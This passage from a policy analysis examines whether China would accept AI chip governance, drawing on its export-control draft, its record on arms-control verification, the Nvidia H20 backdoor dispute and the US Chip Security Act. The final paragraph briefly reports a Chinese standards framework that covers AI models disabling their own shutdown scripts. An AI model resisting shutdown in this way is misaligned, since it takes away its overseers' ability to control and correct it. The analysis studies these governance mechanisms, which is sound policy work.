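| Restrictions on AI chip design at 14 nanometres or below | No | Yes |
| Restrictions on technology for clusters of more than 10,000 chips | No | Yes |
| Automatic licences for open releases | No | No |
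| No export control on access through apps and websites | Yes, if companies monitor users | Mostly |

Concern about leakage explains more of the draft than concern about misuse does. The ministries also included 12 solar technologies, which have little to do with terrorism, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese analysts defended the revision as a way of "preventing the outflow of core technologies". The rules apply when technology leaves China, whereas a policy designed mainly against misuse would restrict who receives it even within China, since criminals there can do as much harm as criminals abroad.

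Neither motive explains the automatic licences, because an open release gives know-how to American competitors as well as weights to criminals. China's wish for foreign users and influence is a better explanation. Commercial pressure may end the openness before safety concerns do. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer notes that larger models cost more to train, which makes companies more tempted to keep them closed and sell access. If Chinese companies stop publishing their best models for that reason, fewer dangerous weights will reach criminals, but the change will not be evidence that Beijing was worried about misuse.

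### Chip features this motive could support

A national register of AI chips would help China keep them from terrorists and criminals without giving foreigners any access. Sellers would record each chip's serial number and owner, check large buyers, and report thefts. Cloud companies would check customers who wanted to rent many chips. Chips could also report their locations to a Chinese agency, which would help police find a stolen batch. Beijing would have other uses for a register, as it would for meters on Ascend chips, so a register would be only weak evidence that it fears terrorists.

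In the October draft, the ministries would restrict the technology for designing advanced AI chips, but the spokesperson said that the rules did not cover products made with the listed technologies. A company that sold finished Ascend chips abroad would not have to register the sale under the draft. Officials worried mainly about chips reaching criminals would probably have started with sales of finished chips.

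Metering could also help with another part of the draft, because exporters have to judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. A signed count of operations would let the ministry check whether a model took 10²⁶ operations to train. The count would be equally useful against leakage, and no foreigner would need to see it.

Outside verification is most plausible for chips that leave China. Aarne and Petrie imagine a group of states that agree on rules for themselves and jointly limit the spread of dangerous AI to everyone else, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for weapons. The United States and China could require location checks on the AI chips they sell to third countries and warn each other when a shipment disappeared, without opening their own data centres to inspection. Beijing would still have to explain the checks to developing countries that it has promised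 easier access to computing power.

Misuse is a poor argument for foreign inspection inside China because terrorists and criminals need so few chips. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of 4 million chips, 4,000 would still be missing, enough for 250 groups with sixteen each. To find those groups, inspectors would need access to almost every machine room in China, and they would learn nearly everything about the country's computing capacity. A secret training run on 50,000 chips would be far too large to hide among 4,000 missing chips, so inspectors could look for one with much less access.

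A cap on training runs would not stop terrorists directly either, since none of them has 50,000 chips. It could prevent anyone from creating a model that terrorists would want, but then it would also restrict the United States and China, and so affect the balance between them. Foreign control of operating licences would help even less against misuse, because Beijing could disable a stolen Ascend chip with its own keys and would not need to give Washington a copy.

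## When China has accepted or refused outside verification of weapons

By the end of 2024, international inspectors had carried out 701 inspections in China under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, but China has never let foreign inspectors count its nuclear warheads. Both kinds of weapon threaten other countries as well as China, so the danger alone cannot explain why China allowed inspections of its chemical plants but not its missile bases.

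### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons completely. China has been attacked with them. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, counts 1,791 documented uses of chemical weapons by Japanese troops in China during the Second World War, with more than 200,000 casualties.

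Each member declares the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chooses some of them to inspect. At most plants, inspectors give five days' notice and stay for up to 24 hours. The treaty caps these routine visits at 20 a year for any one country. In 2016 China received all 20, plus eight at plants with more dangerous chemicals and 11 connected with old Japanese weapons. Of the 701 inspections, 508 were at civilian industrial sites, more than any other country has received. In a paper submitted to the OPCW (2023), China counted 75 industrial inspections since 2018. That is about 15 a year, which is modest for such a large industry.

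Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice. No member has ever done so, and the host is allowed to cover sensitive equipment. Still, by accepting this clause, China agreed to more outside verification than it has for any other weapon.

China had little to lose by ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to *China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an opinion piece from the state broadcaster CGTN, China declared that it had destroyed all its chemical weapon facilities before it ratified. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and Russia about 40,000, and both had to destroy them, which removed their lead over China.

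China also gained by avoiding the treaty's limits on trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out, which would have hurt Chinese exporters. The treaty also obliges Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons its army left in China, which have turned up in more than 120 places, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's State Council Information Office says these weapons have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war and that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them.

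American officials have questioned whether China fully declared its past chemical weapons work. If it did not, China may have accepted inspectors partly because it expected to keep some things from them.

### The nuclear test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last declared test. The treaty is meant to slow the development of new warheads and their spread to more countries. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a permanent ban would preserve a large American lead in test data. China's signature is the best evidence in the nuclear record that it will sometimes accept a rule that keeps it at a disadvantage.

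But China has not ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States. The treaty allows inspections at the site of a suspected test, but only after both countries and several others ratify it. Even then, an inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the executive council, a high threshold that Chinese negotiators had pressed for.

The monitoring network is already running. Its stations pick up shock waves in the ground and low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The first station in China was certified in December 2016, 20 years after China signed the treaty. Four more followed, and a sixth, in Kunming, was certified in August 2025. The stations can detect an explosion, including one in North Korea, but they do not show how many warheads China has or where it keeps them.

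The United States alleges that China still tests nuclear weapons in secret, while Beijing says it has always honoured its moratorium. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment to improve detection of "decoupled" tests, the kind China is accused of conducting. In these tests, the bomb explodes in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. Inspectors at the site might find evidence either way, but nobody can send them without a treaty in force.

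China may also have offered to exchange visits to nuclear laboratories with the United States. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on one source, that Chinese officials raised the idea first. Three days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the reports did not match the facts, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部回应有关中美官员讨论互访核设施的报道* (2026). If CNN's source was right, Beijing was willing to discuss letting a rival visit sensitive sites in exchange for the same access, though a guided tour would reveal much less than an inspection.

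### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. The shared danger was that more countries would get the bomb. The treaty lets China and the four other recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, while all other members have to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. China lets the agency choose sites to inspect from a list of civilian facilities that Beijing draws up.

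China had a few hundred warheads at the time, while the United States and Russia each had more than 10,000. The gap hardly mattered because the treaty did not limit the size of anyone's arsenal. China gained recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, and the treaty barred members such as Japan and South Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, though it did not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea. Joining also spared China the embarrassment of being the only one of the five recognised nuclear states outside the treaty, since France joined the same year.

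The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* attributes China's moves towards non-proliferation from 1992 to pressure from the United States and others. According to the report, this pressure later weakened and China's commitment was unclear. China would have needed less pressure if it had joined mainly out of fear.

### Refusing limits on nuclear arms

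Nuclear war is the greatest danger China shares with the United States and Russia, and the one on which China has accepted the least verification. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and let it inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The treaty expired in early 2026. The United States wants the next agreement to include China, but there are still no negotiations in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

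Beijing usually argues that its arsenal is too far behind to belong in such talks, according to The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026). Outside estimates gave China about 600 warheads in 2025, and the United States and Russia roughly 4,000 each. In the white paper, the government says the countries with the largest arsenals should first make verifiable "drastic and substantive reductions". It wants its own transparency to be voluntary, and says openness about "intentions and policies" matters most. But the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the white paper gives only a limited explanation of why China is expanding its arsenal so much.

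A smaller nuclear power has a good reason for secrecy. An enemy that knew the location of all of its few hundred warheads might hope to destroy them in a first strike, whereas the same knowledge would be less useful against several thousand. Inspections would therefore reduce China's security more than America's, even under identical rules. In the earlier stability model, this means China has a high *s*, the security a country loses by joining.

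China's refusal also depends on politics. It last held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, and later suspended them over Taiwan. Zhao (2024) reports in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials increasingly want the two countries to stabilise their relationship before they deal with nuclear issues. On that view, relations would have to improve before the two countries could address a common danger.

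Beijing's position may have softened a little. On 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi's statement left out the usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. Trump said that morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which suggests that Beijing may accept a limit in return for American cuts. But the leaders did not agree on any limits. Vedomosti's *Рябков: нет оснований для ядерных переговоров РФ, США и КНР* (2026) reports that a day later Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no basis yet for formal disarmament talks.

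China prefers to decide for itself what to disclose and when. In July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine. American officials complained that China had not warned every country concerned and had given those it did warn two hours' notice at most. China's disarmament ambassador called the notice a "goodwill gesture" and the criticism "political manipulation", according to China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). The AI incident channel could easily produce the same dispute, since it also relies on each government's judgement of what to report.

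In the white paper, China says it had to build nuclear weapons to resist "nuclear threats and blackmail" and break the existing monopoly. Its leaders saw the danger and responded by arming, which should trouble anyone who expects fear to produce restraint. Leaders who feared American AI might respond in the same way.

### The locks that China did not get

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. It protects against rogue officers, thieves and some kinds of accident. The United States shared the technology with its main enemy, the Soviet Union, but not with China. It helped the Soviets because an unauthorised launch on their side would have been a disaster for Americans too.

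RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the difference to earlier contact between specialists. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before, which helped the two governments cooperate. Without such a history, cooperation with China and Pakistan faltered, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. American officials also feared that better locks on Pakistan's weapons would encourage it to keep them closer to readiness, which could increase the overall risk.

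RAND's explanation is plausible but hard to prove from only three countries. The Soviet Union also had thousands of warheads that could reach the United States, so Americans had much more to fear from a Soviet accident than from a Chinese one. If China's arsenal had been as large, Americans might have worked harder to overcome the lack of contact.

The episode shows little about what China would accept, because the United States was the reluctant party. The locks also did not involve verification. The country that owns the weapon keeps the codes, and foreigners learn nothing from the locks, so the locks are most like chip features under Chinese control. The Chinese government says it has "reliable technical means" to prevent an unauthorised launch, but outsiders cannot verify this.

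American reluctance could also be a problem for chips. RAND warns that many AI safety methods also make AI more capable. For example, a test of whether a model can hack could help someone train it to hack. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss incident reporting and risk management than to share technical work, but chip governance would need technical work. If Chinese and American engineers designed a tamper-resistant unit together, the Americans would have to show a rival how to protect hardware from intruders, which armies also want to know. RAND's historical argument still favours starting talks early, because specialists who have never met will find it harder to cooperate in an emergency.

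### What the cases have in common

Perhaps China accepts outside checks when it has little to hide, when the rules bind everyone equally, or when staying out might damage its standing or trade.

| | Little to hide | Equal rules | Costly to stay out | What China accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Yes, by its own account | Yes | Yes, in trade and standing | Inspections on its territory |
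| Nuclear test ban | Partly | Yes | Yes, in standing | A signature and monitoring stations |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not tested, since weapons sites stay closed | No, but they favour China | Yes, in standing | Inspections at civilian sites it lists |
| Nuclear arms limits | No | Depends on the treaty | Not much so far | Nothing |

Equal rules are not essential, because China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on privileged terms. It objects to unequal rules when they put it at a disadvantage. The other two conditions fit the cases better. China accepted the most intrusive verification for chemical weapons, where it had declared that it had nothing left to protect. It refused verification for arms limits, where secrecy protects its deterrent and staying out has done it little harm. These four cases cannot show which of the two conditions matters more, because both were present for chemical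 weapons and both are missing for arms limits.

The danger of the weapons probably still mattered. Governments would not have negotiated a chemical weapons treaty if nobody had feared gas, and China had suffered from gas attacks more than most countries. But none of these cases shows China accepting intrusive checks because of the danger alone.

China says it would go further in some areas. In the white paper, it supports a binding agreement to verify the ban on biological weapons and a verifiable treaty to stop production of nuclear material for bombs. Neither offer has been tested, so China could be supporting inspections that it does not expect to happen. The United States rejected a draft verification agreement for biological weapons in 2001, and China insists on negotiating the nuclear treaty in a Geneva forum where any member can block progress.

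China would have a great deal to hide about its chips, and it would currently lose little by refusing verification, since no chip treaty exists. It would lose more by staying out of an agreement that many countries had joined and that restricted trade with nonmembers, but it would still have just as much to hide.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

AI chips are commercial goods that Chinese companies buy by the million, whereas nuclear warheads are few, belong to the military and produce nothing anyone can sell. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, note that the United States and China both consider leadership in AI critical to their economies as well as their security. Limiting warheads can save a government money, but limiting AI computing could slow economic growth, which is one of Chinese leaders' highest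 priorities.

The chemical industry is a better comparison, because it is also large, private and useful. China has let foreign inspectors into hundreds of its chemical factories without giving up its place in the industry. But those inspectors look for substances that a plant should not be making, which may leave traces in pipes and drains. A chip does the same arithmetic whether a training run is permitted or forbidden, and a data centre can switch from one to the other overnight. Inspectors would need continuous records of how much computing each cluster did, and companies would regard those records as trade secrets.

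China should find outside verification easier to accept for chips than for missiles in one respect. Its missiles are safer if nobody can find them, but the largest data centres are hard to hide, so confirming where one is would reveal less than a visit to a missile base. Details about a data centre would still be useful to a rival considering sabotage.

The cases also differ in how well leaders understood the danger. Gas had killed soldiers and civilians long before the chemical treaty, and nuclear negotiators all knew what had happened to Hiroshima. No AI accident has yet killed people on anything like that scale, so Chinese leaders have to rely on forecasts about which experts disagree. Even when leaders knew the danger, inspections did not follow quickly. China tested its first bomb 19 years after Hiroshima, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to inspect each other's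 missile bases until 1987.

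## How China has responded to governance features on chips

On 31 July 2025 the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The CAC was worried about location tracking and remote shutdown, so this dispute is the closest China has come to facing chip governance in its own data centres.

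### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, a fairly weak AI chip, to keep selling in China under American export controls. The Trump administration stopped those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Between those two decisions, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to catch smugglers. Its first version would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days and allowed for later additions, such as a way to slow a chip down, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In its AI Action Plan, published in late July, the White House also told officials to explore location verification.

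China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, had issued its own warning on social media on 21 July. It said some foreign chips and devices might contain deliberate backdoors that would let a manufacturer switch on a microphone or collect data. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

Ten days later, the CAC summoned Nvidia. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC said that serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips and that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions on exported ones. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. The CAC based the summons on China's laws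 on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and did not mention AI safety.

The CAC did not name the experts. They may have been people who write about chip governance, since the Center for a New American Security had proposed in 2024 that chips should need expiring digital keys. If so, research meant to make AI safer helped persuade a Chinese regulator that American chips were dangerous. Ansari's 2026 review still rated remote disablement as speculative, so the claim about shutdown also went further than the published research.

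Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and let nobody access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then wrote a blog post that seemed aimed at Congress as much as at Beijing, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Reber compared mandatory tracking and shutdown features to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in 1993 that let its agencies read users' messages. Few companies adopted it, and a researcher soon found a way to block the agencies' access. CPO Magazine noted that the public had seen no evidence for China's accusation.

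Nvidia's denial is compatible with Congressman Bill Foster's account that the company privately called location checks feasible, because a software update could add a tracking function to a chip that now lacks one. This makes it hard for any manufacturer to reassure a foreign government for long.

State media were less restrained than the regulator. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a commentary headlined "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", as Macao News' *China demands security assurances from Nvidia over AI chip concerns* reports. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, claimed that Nvidia could shut chips down through a hardware backdoor. It also made complaints unrelated to espionage, saying that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, according to SemiWiki's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe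 for China*.

The authorities then pressured buyers. They sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). They also called in ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu to explain their purchases.

Nvidia faced little legal risk at this stage, because the laws behind the summons allow fines of only about 500,000 yuan ($70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been more serious. In 2023 the CAC reviewed the American memory-chip maker Micron and failed it within two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and private companies became wary of buying them.

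### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese suspicion of American chips soon spread beyond the H20. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Washington later allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 in China, but according to Bessent, Chinese companies ordered few.

By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The CAC has apparently never published a technical finding about the H20, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers found anything.

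Nvidia has since begun to openly offer something like the function that Beijing accused it of hiding. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI computing, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. Chinese officials could fairly point out that they had predicted American tracking of AI chips 16 months earlier, although a program that customers know about is not a backdoor.

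### What the Chip Security Act would require

In June 2026, Congressman Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor in the House of Representatives, offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the US Commerce Department one year to make a final rule requiring every AI data-centre chip that leaves the United States to come with a reliable way of telling whether it has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". That definition covers China because it includes every country under a US arms embargo.

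Commerce could choose among several methods:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- written assurances from a trustworthy company, normally an American one, that keeps continuous control of the chips
- timing checks against a trusted server, using software or firmware
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted

A chip might therefore comply without any tracking function. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the Act calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which would let anyone with something to hide move it off-site before the auditors arrived.

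Cost is not a big obstacle to the timing checks. CSIS cites estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update and $2.5–12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers. CSIS gives more weight to critics who say that chips that regularly contact an outside server give attackers a new way in, and that many secure data centres have no outside connection.

In response to fears of remote shutdown, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and that a chip would keep working normally even if someone moved it. It also says that a timing check could locate a chip only to within about 50 miles and could not reveal which model the chip was running.

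Huizenga's text says only that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require features such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip work only in certain places. It does not prohibit them, and another clause preserves whatever powers the Secretary has under other laws. The Commerce Department would also study stronger mechanisms every year for several years and could make them compulsory later. It could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. A Chinese lawyer advising a data centre would have good reason to mention these provisions.

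The bill also addresses the gap left by Chinese chips. Commerce would compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American companies and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers could not deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce might therefore drop the location checks on Nvidia's chips if Huawei exported enough Ascend chips without them.

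The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called his endorsement significant. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. The measures were not yet law on 4 December, and the final text may differ from Huizenga's, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

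### Chinese reactions to the bill

In July 2026, China's embassy in Washington responded to reports that the Senate would add three bills to its defence bill: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. Embassy spokesperson Liu Chang warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and told Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). In the published remarks, Liu did not single out location tracking. Xi's objection to overstretching national security, made in Shanghai that same week, would apply equally to all three bills.

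Chinese commentators had been more specific in 2025. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee under the industry ministry, said that customers around the world might abandon Nvidia over fears of "remote shutdowns or data theft". Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, accepted that companies could put tracking functions on chips but thought this would destroy Nvidia's business. Both expected Chinese chipmakers to gain (Ma, 2025, *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*). Other commentators quoted by Asia Times said that other American chips might face similar investigations.

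The fullest argument against the bill came from *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, written for the state broadcaster CGTN by Jessica Durdu, a doctoral candidate at China Foreign Affairs University. Durdu accepts that the United States has legitimate security concerns and that export controls can be prudent, but she objects to putting surveillance inside the chip, where hackers might exploit it. She points out that American officials already hide trackers in some chip shipments, which lets them enforce the rules without changing the chips. She also claims that American chips may already contain "license locking" and "usage monitoring". These correspond to renewable licences and metering, two of the main proposals for chip governance.

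Durdu's alternative, putting trackers in shipping crates, would not help with an agreement on AI safety. A tracker can show where a crate went, but not where the chips go once someone unpacks them or how much computing they do.

### Spying, export controls or industrial policy

China had at least three reasons to be hostile, and all of them would have produced much the same statements in July 2025.

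| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Evidence that fits badly | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of spying or shutdown | The strongest advice against the H20 concerned government and security work | State media also complained that the chip was not advanced | Whether China would buy the chip after inspecting its design and taking charge of its keys |
| Resentment of export controls | The embassy made one complaint about all three bills | Ordinary commercial users received milder advice | Whether the objections would fade if Washington lifted the controls but kept the tracking |
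| Protection of Chinese chipmakers | The reported ban in state-funded data centres covered all foreign AI chips | Regulators let companies go on buying some Nvidia chips | Whether Beijing would also discourage a foreign chip that had no tracking function |

The fear of shutdown is reasonable. In April 2025 the US government showed that it could cut off H20 sales overnight, and a remote switch would also let it disable chips that Chinese companies had already bought and installed. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes China's government as wary of American control over its supply of advanced chips. The concern about data is harder to assess. The timing check that the bill's supporters describe reveals very little, but Chinese officials would have to trust that an American company had installed nothing else.

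Resentment of export controls is also practical, because location checks would take chips away from Chinese companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smuggling continues. A government that wanted those chips to keep arriving would oppose a working location check even if it had no security flaws.

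The Micron case supports the other two explanations over a specific fear of tracking. Micron makes memory, and nobody had accused it of hiding a location function when its products failed the CAC's security review in 2023. Chinese regulators were already using security rules against an American chip company two years before the Chip Security Act. Protecting domestic industry was probably not their only aim, though, since Intel would have been an obvious target. A Chinese association with official backing called for a review of Intel in 2024, but the government had taken no substantial action by the time of the H20 summons.

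Chinese chipmakers were ready to benefit from the dispute. Emerging Technology Observatory's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025) notes that Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, reported revenue growth of more than 4,000% in August 2025. But that growth came in the first half of the year, before the summons, so the dispute did not cause it. Discouraging the H20 also hurt China, because its AI companies were short of computing power. Beijing might have accepted that harm for security or for long-term independence, so we can't infer its motive from the decision alone.

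The timing is equally ambiguous. Chinese companies had been buying H20s since 2024, and the CAC acted two weeks after Washington reopened sales and about a week after the White House backed location checks. It might have been reacting to the location checks out of concern about security, or to the reopened sales to gain leverage in trade negotiations. The best sign that the security concern was at least partly sincere is that government and commercial users received different advice, which a pure trade protest would not have needed.

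### A feature that offered China no safety

The dispute is almost no evidence of whether China fears AI catastrophe, whichever of these motives mattered most. In the earlier model, China accepts a loss of security, *s*, in return for a fall in the chance of catastrophe from *p* to *r*. An American location check on the H20 would have imposed some *s* on China without limiting anyone's training runs, so *r* would have equalled *p*. Accepting the check would have made China worse off at every value of *p*, so a leader who put the risk of catastrophe at 50% would have objected as readily as one who put it at zero.

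The Chip Security Act has the same drawback. Its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, where most of the largest American training clusters are, and China would have no right to check anything. Its sponsors also present it as a way to win. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). That would not persuade any Chinese government to cooperate, even one that feared losing control of AI.

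A mutual arrangement would differ in nearly every respect Beijing complained about. The same check would apply to Nvidia's chips in Texas and Huawei's in Guizhou, a joint body would run the servers, and both sides would have approved the design. Nobody has offered China such an arrangement, so its hostility to the H20 was not a refusal of one.

The dispute reveals a problem that a mutual arrangement would also face. The *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, but a company can hardly prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. It would have to disclose the design, and inspectors would then have to confirm that the factory had built exactly that design. The flexHEG proposal would solve part of this by making the guarantee processor open source, but the design of the AI chip beside it would remain a trade secret.

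Beijing would have little reason to fear an American backdoor in Huawei's Ascend chips, which Chinese engineers design. American officials would instead worry that the chips could send false reports. China's main concerns would be how much the reports revealed and who could act on them, and the H20 case provides little evidence about either.

### Chip rules under Chinese control

China already has a way to keep untrusted chips out of important systems. Under the cybersecurity review system, which dates from 2020, any of 13 ministries and agencies can raise a concern about a product. The review office can then open a case only with approval from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a high-level party body. If the product fails, operators of critical infrastructure cannot buy it. This is a form of security certification in which only Chinese officials see the evidence. It excludes chips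 with unwanted functions but does not require any chip to report its location or record how much computing it does.

China has gone a little further in registering computing power. In May 2025 the industry ministry issued an action plan for connecting the country's public computing centres, with a common system of identifiers for computing resources due by 2026. The ministry wants customers to be able to find spare capacity and move work to it. A regulator could also use the identifiers to see where much of the country's computing power is, though the plan does not call for a meter on each chip or signed reports from it.

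Two ideas from the standards committee TC260 would fit such a register. It has recommended chips that check their own software at start-up, and in 2024 it proposed registering AI systems above a computing threshold. If Beijing applied both measures together to Ascend chips, it would have much of what chip governance needs, and China would hold all the keys. Beijing does not appear to have officially proposed this. The H20 dispute does not rule it out, because the CAC objected to foreigners tracking Chinese users, not to the Chinese state doing so.

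No Chinese official appears to have publicly cited AI catastrophe as a reason to adopt or reject governance features on chips. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security wrote about data and espionage, and the embassy wrote about trade. TC260 came closest in its September 2026 framework, which covers models that disable their own shutdown scripts and, separately, chip flaws that attackers could exploit. One response to such models would be a hardware switch that no model could rewrite, with keys held in Beijing, but the committee did not suggest it.
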